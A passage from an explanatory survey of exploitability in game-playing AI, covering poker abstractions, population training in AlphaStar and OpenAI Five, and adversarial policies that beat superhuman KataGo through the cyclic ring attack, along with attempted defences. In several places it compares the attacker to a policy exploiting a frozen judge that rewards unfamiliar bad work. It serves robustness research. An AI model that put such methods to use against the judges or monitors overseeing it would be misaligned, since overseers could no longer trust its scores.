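The curve has the shape of ordinary overfitting, in which a model's error on its training data keeps falling while its error on new data falls and then rises. But the cause is different, because the simplified game differs from hold'em by design, and running the solver longer doesn't reduce that difference the way collecting more training data narrows a gap that is partly due to chance. Grouping hands more finely did help in these experiments. Stopping early would also help, but choosing when to stop requires measuring exploitability in the real game.

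Exploitability in the simplified game is in effect a proxy score, and it diverged from the true score without any opponent or judge to fool. The solver was only optimizing a target that differed somewhat from the intended one. Such a difference could even help. When the researchers solved a version that gave winners a 7% bonus, the resulting strategy was less exploitable in real hold'em (261 mb) than the equilibrium of the unmodified simplified game (267 mb).

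A year later, *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) removed the overfitting by simplifying the game for only one player. In the usual method, both players group the same hands together, so neither can punish a mistake if doing so requires telling those hands apart. In the new method, the opponent sees the real cards and plays best responses through almost all of the game, so training reduces real exploitability. The learner still groups its hands, but it converges on the least exploitable strategy possible with that grouping. The method produced the least exploitable limit hold'em strategy reported by then.

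### AlphaExploitem: adjusting the trade during play

A restricted Nash response fixes the balance between exploitation and safety before the first hand. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) instead trained an agent to adjust to its opponent during a session. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, processes all earlier hands against the current opponent, while other parts of the agent handle the current hand.

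The agent trained against a league of its highest-rated earlier versions, a wider collection of past versions, and a fixed set of hand-written weak players, such as one that almost always raises and another that almost always folds. Murgoci and colleagues then tested the agent on Kuhn and Leduc poker against these weak players and others it had not trained against. They also ran it with the record of earlier hands hidden. The table gives average winnings per hand for the agent, an equilibrium player, and a perfect best response to each opponent.

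| Game and opponents | With record | Record hidden | Equilibrium player | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, familiar | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, familiar | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The record of earlier hands accounts for about half the agent's winnings in Leduc and more than that in Kuhn. A network trained with the record might play unusually badly without it, which would exaggerate the difference. But an agent trained only in a league, with no access to earlier hands, also won about 0.5 per hand in Leduc, so the exaggeration there is probably small.

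In Leduc, the agent won about 72% of what a best response would win against familiar opponents, but only 60% against new ones. In Kuhn, its share fell from about 94% to 49%. Murgoci and colleagues conclude from the Leduc scores that the agent exploits new opponents as well as familiar ones, but those scores don't account for the new opponents being easier to exploit. Much of what the agent learned still carried over, since it won more than twice as much as the equilibrium player against new opponents in both games.

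The evidence for its safety is weaker. In Leduc the agent came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player, but as in rock-paper-scissors, a highly exploitable player can do that too. Exploitability would be a stricter test, but for an agent that adapts, it has to be measured over a whole session rather than a single hand, because an opponent could play badly on purpose until the agent starts exploiting the apparent weakness, and then punish the change. None of the test opponents did this. All but one kept to a single policy, and the exception, in Kuhn poker, switched between two styles every 50 hands regardless of what the agent did.

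## Laser tag and StarCraft: training against a population of opponents

A restricted Nash response requires a model of the opponent and a game that a computer can solve. StarCraft II, in which a player has roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step, offers neither. Researchers who work on such games instead train the learner against a population, a collection of policies that stand in for the opponents it might meet. The result depends on which policies the population contains, how many there are, and how often the learner plays each one.

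### Partners from another training run

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) measured how much agents overfit to each other when they learn together. In its laser tag game, two agents move around a grid, each seeing 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. An agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. This sends the other agent, which loses no points, to another part of the map. Each agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning and treated the other as part of its environment.

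The researchers repeated the training several times with different random seeds. Every run produced two agents that had only ever played each other. They then paired the first agent of each run with the second agent of every run, recorded the average combined score over 100 episodes and arranged the scores in a square table, which they call a joint-policy correlation matrix. Its diagonal holds the pairs that trained together, and the other cells hold pairs of strangers. With D for the average score on the diagonal and O for the average elsewhere,

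average proportional loss = (D − O) / D.

The loss was 34.2% on the smallest map, about 60% on a larger one, and 71.7% on the largest, where an agent sees less of what is going on. The strangers had trained with the same algorithm under identical conditions, so the drop reflects how much each agent depended on its partner's particular habits.

The score adds up both agents' points, so a low score means that the two strangers tagged each other less often in total, not that one beat the other. Agents trained together had apparently learned to meet in predictable ways. When Lanctot and colleagues replaced the tagging with apples that each agent could collect by itself, the loss in score almost disappeared.

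Both agents in these runs changed during training, so each met many versions of its partner. But those versions all came from a single line of development, and the result was the same kind of narrowness as in *Territory Paint Wars*.

### Policy-space response oracles

The remedy that Lanctot and colleagues propose is called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An oracle here is a routine that returns a best response, or something close to one. The algorithm runs as follows:

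1. Give each player a population of one policy, which moves at random.
2. Play each policy in one population against each policy in the other and enter the average scores in a table. The table defines a small game in which the only move is to choose a policy.
3. Solve the small game. The solution, called a meta-strategy, states how often each player should use each of its policies.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other player's meta-strategy. These opponents stay frozen, so the new policy approaches a best response to the mixture.
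5. Add the new policies to the populations, fill in the missing scores and return to step 3.

Suppose both populations start with rock, and step 3 computes an equilibrium. The best response to rock is paper. In a game with only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next addition is scissors. Once the table contains all three throws, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat it.

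Several older methods are versions of PSRO that differ only in the meta-strategy. Putting all the weight on the opponent's newest finished policy gives iterated best response, the procedure that cycles in rock-paper-scissors. Weighting every past policy equally gives fictitious play. Using an equilibrium of the small game as the meta-strategy gives double oracle, which is certain to reach an equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game but may have to list every strategy first.

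An equilibrium meta-strategy also has a weakness, because it can assign zero probability to some policies, and the learner then gets no practice against opponents that play like them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore guarantee every policy in the population a minimum share of the games.

The laser tag experiments used a faster approximation of PSRO that trains a fixed number of levels in parallel, each against a mixture of the levels up to its own. The table compares ten levels of this method with the independent learners.

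| Game | Independent, same run | Independent, strangers | Loss | Population, same run | Population, strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Apple gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |

In laser tag, training against a population lowered the agents' score with a familiar partner by about 7% and nearly tripled their score with strangers on the largest map. Most of the benefit came from the first five levels. On that map, the loss from playing with strangers was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten.

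In Leduc poker, PSRO and its faster version initially reduced exploitability more quickly than Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious play, but their exploitability levelled off at a higher value. They won more against fixed programs, however. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that their method traded some precision for the ability to exploit a range of opponents, much as a restricted Nash response does. Each addition to the population also requires a full run of reinforcement learning, and work on reducing this training continues, for example in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026).

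### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies on a map that is only partly visible to each of them. Each player chooses one of three races, which have different units and buildings. The game is highly non-transitive. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learned the game by league training.

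AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, which alone placed it above 84% of ranked players. Imitation also taught it strategies it was unlikely to discover by trial and error, because an agent that fights well on the ground does worse when it first tries aircraft. During the later reinforcement learning, a penalty for departing from the imitation policy kept AlphaStar from abandoning these strategies.

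Twelve agents in three roles then trained for 44 days. As they improved, frozen copies of them joined the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

| Role | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy | Return to the imitating policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | 35% current main agents; 50% all frozen players; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents that it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
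| Main exploiter (3) | Current main agents, plus their past versions while it wins less than 20% of games | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| League exploiter (6) | All frozen players | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a copy, with 25% probability |

Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters look for strategies that no other agent in the league can beat. Neither has to play well in general. When an exploiter finds a weakness, a copy of the exploiter stays in the league as a permanent opponent, and resetting the original makes it more likely to find a different weakness. Only the main agents are meant for use outside the league.

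Vinyals and colleagues choose frozen opponents by a rule they call prioritized fictitious self-play. If x_B is agent A's current win rate against player B, then A's next opponent is B with probability

f(x_B) / (the sum of f(x_C) over all candidates C), where f(x) = (1 − x)^p.

The number p sets how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. An opponent that A always beats gets no games. Suppose p is 2 and A wins 90% of its games against each of 899 players but loses every game to one exploiter. Drawing opponents evenly would give the exploiter about 0.1% of the games, so losing to it would barely lower A's average result. The rule gives the exploiter 10%, which moves the training target from the average result towards the worst one.

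A newly reset exploiter loses nearly every game against the strongest opponents and learns little from them. Main exploiters therefore choose among past versions using the weighting f(x) = x(1 − x), where x is their probability of winning. This favours opponents that they beat about half the time.

To find out what each part contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments with one map, one race and 10 billion steps. They compared four ways of choosing opponents, using main agents only. The Elo ratings in the table measure strength against a common set of test agents. The last column gives an agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it did worst against, averaged over training.

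| Training opponents | Elo rating | Win rate against the toughest past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current self | 1,519 | 46% |
| Past versions, drawn evenly | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

In this experiment, adding past opponents to self-play raised the agent's rating by only 21 points, but it protected the agent against bad match-ups. An agent trained by pure self-play typically lost more games than it won against at least one of its own earlier versions. Training only against past versions prevented this forgetting but produced a much weaker player.

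Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also compared whole leagues, with each league playing its least exploitable mixture of players. The score rose from 6% without exploiters to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds. The ratings may somewhat overstate the full league's advantage, because the test agents included 20 league exploiters from a full league.

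The non-transitivity in the league's match results mostly involved exploiters. Counting only win rates of at least 70%, Vinyals and colleagues found about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved an exploiter and about 200 among main agents only. Exploiters outnumber main agents, which explains some of this 15,000-fold difference but probably not all of it. The newer main agents consistently beat both the older ones and the exploiters.

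The finished agents reached Grandmaster level with all three races and rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. They played under anonymous accounts, and the final evaluation was 30 games per race, so opponents could not study them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

The matchmaking rule also works without exploiters and on modest hardware. Gavin and Bronz (2026) trained a team of simulated drones to catch another drone in nets, in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each side played half its episodes against the newest opponent and half against frozen ones, drawn by the formula above with p = 2. They report that the resulting policies adapted better to different opponents. Training took about five and a half hours on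 one desktop computer, whereas each AlphaStar agent trained on 32 specialized processors for 44 days.

### OpenAI Five and the public

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger test of repeated play. OpenAI Five trained for ten months, without exploiters, on Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It played 80% of its games against its current policy and 20% against older ones, to help it remember how to beat strategies it no longer met. In April 2019 it defeated the world champions 2–0 in a version of the game limited to 17 of its 117 heroes.

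OpenAI knew that clever strategies could exploit its earlier one-on-one program, but it did not know how exploitable OpenAI Five was. To find out, it let anyone play against the system for four days. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%). Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, and excluding those, its win rate was 99.0%.

Of the 3,193 teams that took part, 29 accounted for all 42 of the bots' losses. One team won ten games, and only three others won three in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports reported in *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* that the most successful team won its ten games in a row by consistently split-pushing, which means attacking different parts of the map at once and avoiding a decisive group fight.

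That strategy fits what Berner and colleagues observed about how the system played. Early in training, it concentrated on large group fights and fell far behind when the other team avoided them. The final version managed its resources better but still relied heavily on group battles. The strategy may have worked because it exploited this reliance, but ten games by one strong team are not a controlled test.

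OpenAI Five could win 99% of its games against the public and still have a repeatable weakness. The average team played little more than two games, too few to search for a flaw, so the win rate mostly measures strength against people playing normally. The team that found a working strategy could apparently use it repeatedly, because OpenAI Five did not learn between games. For a frozen system, the number of people who find an exploit matters less than whether they can repeat it and tell others.

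### The spinning-top argument

A game with more ways to play needs a larger population of opponents to cover them. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the number of ways to play shrinks as players improve. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everyone. It is widest at fairly low skill and narrows again towards perfect play, where style matters less.

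They prove that the wide part exists. In Go, a player could use its first stones to spell out an identification number and still have time to win or lose. Suppose every strategy in a set does this, then looks up both players' numbers in a shared table to see which should win, and plays on or resigns accordingly. The table can list either player as the winner of each pairing, so it can be set up to make the strategies beat one another in a cycle. The longer the players can exchange signals before the result is settled, the longer the cycle can be. For Go, the proof gives a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, because they lose some games on purpose.

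The narrowing at high skill is a hypothesis, and the consequences for training depend on it. In the simplest version, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within layers. Training repeatedly replaces a member of the population with a new strategy that beats all the current members. If the population already contains a complete layer, the new strategy must come from a higher one. If it contains only part of a layer, the new strategy may come from the same layer, and training can keep cycling within it.

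Czarnecki and colleagues prove that training converges for a population that starts above the widest layer if it has at least as many members as there are strategies in the lowest layer it occupies. A population that starts entirely below the widest layer needs as many members as that layer has strategies. Starting with stronger strategies can therefore reduce the number of members needed, which is one reason to start AlphaStar's training from human games. Developers can't use this result to choose the number of opponents, because finding the size of the layers would require searching the whole game.

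Real games don't have such tidy layers, so the researchers also tested the idea by simulation. For each of several board games, they created about 1,000 players by varying the depth and random seed of standard search programs, and added some that tried to lose. They then simulated training with populations of different sizes. Training with small populations cycled, but above a critical size it reached the strongest players in almost all the games. Some artificial games behaved differently. In Colonel Blotto, for example, where players divide troops among battlefields, the number of strategies a player has to mix kept growing with skill.

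The sampling may exaggerate how narrow the top is, because the strongest players in the board games were deep searches by the same few programs, and deep searches tend to agree on a move. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used data from human games and found strong non-transitivity among players rated 1,300 to 1,700. The simple theory suggests that the smallest population that makes training converge should be the same size as the largest group of strategies that beat one another in a cycle, but the two sizes did not always match.

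A superhuman program can also be far from the best possible play. After OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent for two months with the finished software, and it won over 98% of its games against the first. There may therefore be plenty of room for cycles above the level of the best humans, as the superhuman Go programs that lose to otherwise weak opponents suggest.

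### Population size and resistance to new attackers

AlphaStar's experiments changed the size of the league, the opponents' roles and the matchmaking all at once. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) varied the number of opponents in a simpler setup. In their version of laser tag, an agent loses a point when it gets hit, which makes the game zero-sum. They trained a protagonist against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between improving the opponents against a frozen protagonist and improving the protagonist against all the frozen opponents.

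The researchers then froze the protagonist and trained new attackers against it, as in the exploitability tests for Pong. Every protagonist had trained for 25 million steps, and the attackers could train for up to 50 million. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to get ahead of protagonists trained by ordinary self-play. They needed almost twice as many against a protagonist that had trained with 80 opponents.

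Each of the 80 opponents trained for as long as the protagonist did, so the defender used about 80 times as much computation to roughly double the attacker's work. Attackers that kept training still beat the defender on average, but against self-play agents, the attackers' average results got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave attribute this to unstable attacker training and to large differences between self-play agents, some of which were hard to beat from the start. Training against a population delayed the first successful attack and made the outcome more predictable.

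In their other game, Simple Push, the protagonist has to work out which of two landmarks is the real target by watching an opponent that already knows. Training against two opponents made the protagonist clearly more robust than self-play did, and training against 16 was no better than training against two. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends more on how many high-level strategies a game allows than on how much information the players observe.

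The attacks on Simple Push worked only after the researchers added a channel through which the players could send each other arbitrary symbols. The symbols had no effect on the game or the score, and a perfect player would have ignored them. Attackers could beat self-play agents when there were 50 possible symbols, but not when there were fewer than 25. The channel let attackers put a victim into situations its training had not covered, without playing the game any better. A policy that writes answers for a judge has much more room to do the same to the judge.

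Different starting weights add little variety among opponents, which may be why training against 80 of them achieved so little in laser tag. Czempin and Gleave ask whether fewer opponents would be enough if they were trained to be as different from one another as possible. AlphaStar's exploiters are one way to create such differences, since each has its own target and regularly restarts training. Nobody in these studies trained a fresh attacker for a long time against a finished AlphaStar agent, so they don't show how well a full league holds up against a determined search for weaknesses.

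## Go: weak programs that beat superhuman ones

Researchers searched for weaknesses in KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any human, by training new programs solely to beat a frozen copy of it. The best of these programs win almost every game against KataGo at its usual superhuman settings, yet they lose to human amateurs. Programs trained this way are called adversarial policies, and the method comes from earlier experiments with simulated robots.

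### Simulated robots that win without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked virtual robots that compete in a physics simulator. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The others were a penalty shootout and two kinds of sumo wrestling. Another team had trained the robots by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion timesteps. Gleave and colleagues froze each robot and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new opponent against it, rewarding only wins. The new opponent's training took 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of its victim's, and ran for about eight hours on four processor cores.

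The new blocker won 86% of its games without standing up, compared with 47% for the blocker from self-play. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without touching it. In humanoid sumo, where falling means losing, the new opponent knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two victims, kneeling worked less well than ordinary wrestling.

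To find out how the adversarial blocker won, the researchers hid it from the runner by replacing the runner's information about its opponent with a typical starting position. Blinding the runner this way raised an ordinary blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but against the adversarial blocker, the blinded runner won 99% of its games. The adversary had therefore been winning because of what the runner observed. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to win, since a blocker that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of its games.

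The attack also needed enough influence over what the victim observed. It did much worse in sumo between four-legged "ants", whose joint positions give the opponent 15 numbers to observe instead of 24. Ants are also harder to topple, which could also explain the difference, but the result fits the later finding that attacks on Simple Push worked only with an added channel for arbitrary symbols.

Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runner and repeated the attack. The new adversary won at least as often as the first, this time by lying in the runner's path and tripping it. Retraining had apparently removed one weakness and left another. It also made the runner worse against ordinary blockers. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to play them, and one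 retrained against both kinds lost to the ordinary blocker 57% of the time, up from 48%.

A frozen victim is a realistic target because, as Gleave and colleagues point out, developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults. Freezing the model also gives an attacker a target that never adapts.

The basic method suits zero-sum games. In a cooperative game, an attacker can ruin its partner's score by refusing to cooperate, which exposes no weakness in the partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that plain adversarial training leads to this kind of sabotage, and proposes a variant that avoids it and still finds weaknesses in frozen policies.

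### Training against a frozen KataGo

The simulated robots were clumsy by human standards, so a lack of skill might explain their failures. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested that explanation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They used KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Given a position, KataGo's neural network estimates who will win and assigns a probability to each possible next move. A tree search improves on these estimates by following promising moves and evaluating the resulting positions. How well KataGo plays depends largely on the number of positions it searches per move, measured in visits. KataGo learns by self-play, training its network to predict the moves the search chooses and the winner of each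 game.

Wang and colleagues adapted this procedure so that the learner played against a frozen KataGo and trained only on data from its own turns. Training on KataGo's turns as well would have taught the learner to imitate KataGo, when the aim was to exploit it.

They also changed how the search picks the opponent's replies. An ordinary search uses the player's own network, which makes sense in self-play but not against a different opponent. The adversary's search used KataGo's network instead, so it could look for sequences in which KataGo would blunder, even if a good human player would not. This requires running KataGo's network on any position, which anyone with a downloaded copy can do, but not reading its weights. They mostly used a version that treated KataGo as if it played without search. Simulating KataGo's search is more accurate but multiplies the computation by the number of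 visits.

The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against the finished KataGo, so the researchers used a curriculum. They trained it first against an early version of KataGo and moved it to a later one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once it reached the newest network, they increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits. Each opponent stayed frozen while the adversary trained against it, and all of them came from the same self-play run.

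The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the area that KataGo dominated. Human players would usually agree that the scattered stones were lost and remove them, but the computer rules that KataGo had trained under leave them on the board, where they prevent the area around them from counting as KataGo's. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, ending the game with the adversary ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

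Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that kept KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. When the researchers repeated the attack on this version, the new adversary found a second weakness with much wider consequences.

### How the cyclic attack works

Stones of the same colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. When two opposing groups surround each other and neither is safe, the players race to fill the liberties of each other's group.

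In the cyclic attack, the adversary builds a group that KataGo surrounds with a closed ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, trapping it between the inner group and the outer stones. A human player would notice the danger and rescue the ring. KataGo rates it as safe and plays elsewhere until the adversary fills its last liberties and captures all of it, which usually decides the game. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

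Nobody is sure why Go networks misjudge rings. The Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* gives one example of a shortcut that could mislead them. Players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of those points, the eye is normally false and won't protect the group. In a ring, two eyes that look false by this test can be real, because the stones beside them connect around the ring. This shape is called the two-headed dragon, and it also confuses human beginners.

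In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu described a similar problem with counting liberties. A network could estimate a group's liberties by passing counts from each stone to its neighbours, which would work in more than 99.9% of cases. On a ring, the counts could travel all the way round, so that the network counts the same liberties twice. Wu was more than 70% confident in the broad explanation that the network learns a local method that nearly always works, and that the training games contain too few ring positions to correct it.

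Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on a position containing a ring with its activity on the same position after one stone was changed to break the ring. The difference was concentrated in a few channels of one layer, and later training on ring positions changed the same channels.

### Win rates, cost and transfer

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is much stronger than the best human players. The cyclic adversary beat the patched program at that setting in 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 95.7%. It beat the unpatched version in 97.3% of games, so the patch did not create the weakness.

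KataGo's results improved only slowly with more search. The adversary won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% when it used ten million. Each figure comes from only 50 games, so the second could be off by about 12 percentage points either way. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

Training the adversary took about 2,200 days of computation on one graphics processor, just under 14% of the computation used to train KataGo's network. That is expensive for a hobbyist, and none of the simple hand-written attacks that Wang and colleagues tried worked well against the patched program. People had played against KataGo and used it for analysis since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. As with OpenAI Five, extensive ordinary play revealed little about what a determined attacker could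 do.

The adversary transferred poorly to superhuman programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are still far higher than its general skill would predict. Its search was also still predicting KataGo's replies, which often differed from the moves the other programs made.

People used the attack against other Go programs much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. On a public server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

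The adversaries play Go badly. Human amateurs beat both the passing and cyclic adversaries, and when the team let the public play the cyclic one for a month, even novices could beat it.

### The narrow attacker and the unprepared victim

The adversary overfitted by design to a fixed opponent, like the learner that always played paper. An early version, trained against an early KataGo network, did poorly against later networks, and the finished adversary did poorly against that early network. Letting the adversary search more than 600 positions per move didn't improve its results, which suggests that its success doesn't depend on careful calculation.

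However, the adversary also learned to exploit a misjudgment of rings that is common to many programs. The exact moves that draw KataGo into building a ring depend on KataGo's habits, which probably explains the low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, but a person who understood the misjudgment could adapt the moves to each program. A second judge that resembles the first may therefore share its errors, even if an output tuned to the first doesn't fool the second straight away.

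KataGo's failure had a different cause. It trained by self-play, so its opponent kept improving and was never fixed for long. But every opponent was another version of KataGo, and these versions seldom built rings or attacked them. KataGo therefore got an enormous amount of practice in the positions that strong, similar players create, but almost none in positions with rings. The agents in *Territory Paint Wars* had the same problem on a small scale.

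The result also contradicts the simplest version of the spinning-top theory, in which every strategy at a higher level of skill beats every strategy at a lower one. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. This cycle runs from near the bottom of the skill range to the top, so its members can't be sorted into such levels. Go may well become more transitive among players who are trying to play well, but an attacker has no reason to play that way.

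A frozen judge is like KataGo, and the policy it trains is like the adversary. KataGo's losses show that a judge could be far more skilled than the policy on ordinary work and still reward bad work of a kind it had rarely seen. Making the judge more capable overall might not remove such gaps. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and recommend testing strong systems in other games and settings.

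### Three ways to defend a Go program

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to expect that defending KataGo would succeed. Go programs are vastly stronger than humans, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the main weakness is simple enough to explain to a novice. Because Go is zero-sum, playing well against attackers also doesn't have to mean playing worse against other opponents.

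"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" sets three tests for a robust program. The program should not lose games through blunders that a human would avoid, an attacker should need a lot of computation to beat it, and extra search during play should be enough to correct its mistakes. The paper then examines three defences by training new attackers against each defended program.

| Defended program | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
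|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
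| Transformer program | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

#### Practice on known attack positions

KataGo's developers had already begun the first defence. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples. This change steadily reduced the original adversary's win rate. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits per move.

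Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved networks, using about half as much computation as its original training. It began winning again, in 47% of games at 4,096 visits, with a slightly different version of the same attack.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on networks with more than twice as much of this practice. The original adversary's win rate had dropped to 0%, but further training raised it to 92%, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence. The new attack was again only a slight variation on the old one. Giving the networks more search weakened these attacks but did not stop them. For example, one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536, according to the project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

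In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to the training data. Another retrained adversary still beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. It made KataGo build a larger, more elongated ring. This win rate was higher than the one against the December network at the same level of search, but the attacker was different, so the increase doesn't mean that the May network was easier to exploit.

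One adversary, which started from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, found a different weakness. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position. The adversary set up a situation in which KataGo gave away two stones, apparently to capture one back, but the repetition rule forbade that capture. Giving away the stones revived a group that had seemed dead. Extra search corrected this mistake more easily than the misjudgment of rings. The attack shows that practice on cyclic positions does little to fix an unrelated weakness, even one that KataGo's network had the information to avoid, since its input marks moves that are illegal because of repetition.

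#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence, iterated adversarial training, keeps training both the defender and the attacker. Tseng and colleagues started with an unprotected KataGo and Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. They then froze the defender and trained the attacker until it won most games at a set level of search or used up its computing budget.

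The defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each new attacker at 256 visits, and it kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds. The attackers kept finding new rings, though, which differed in size, location and the stones inside. Humans find these differences minor and the new rings no harder to deal with, but the defender's training on one kind of ring didn't carry over reliably to the next.

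After nine rounds, the researchers trained a new attacker from the same early version as the one that found the gift attack, without access to the intermediate defenders. Using less than 5% of the computation that went into the defended program, it won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page of the project website, describes how the attacker gets the defender to build pairs of stones two points apart, a shape that is strong in normal games. The pairs gradually join into a ring.

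At 4,096 visits, the same attacker won only 4% of its games and had stopped improving. This is an improvement over the undefended KataGo, which the original adversary quickly learned to beat at high search after beating it at low search. A second new attacker also failed against heavy search. Nine rounds of training therefore made the program substantially harder for anyone with a moderate budget to attack.

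But the last attacker in the series, which had more training, still won 42% of its games when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. Its total training used 26% as much computation as went into the defended program. The fresh attacker's 4% is therefore better evidence about what an attack of that size could achieve than about whether the weakness was gone.

#### A different kind of network

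The third defence used a vision transformer to test a possible cause of the weakness. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which build up their representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that this encouraged the local shortcuts that fail on rings. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, explains that a vision transformer can relate distant parts of an image directly, so it might handle a ring too large for local processing.

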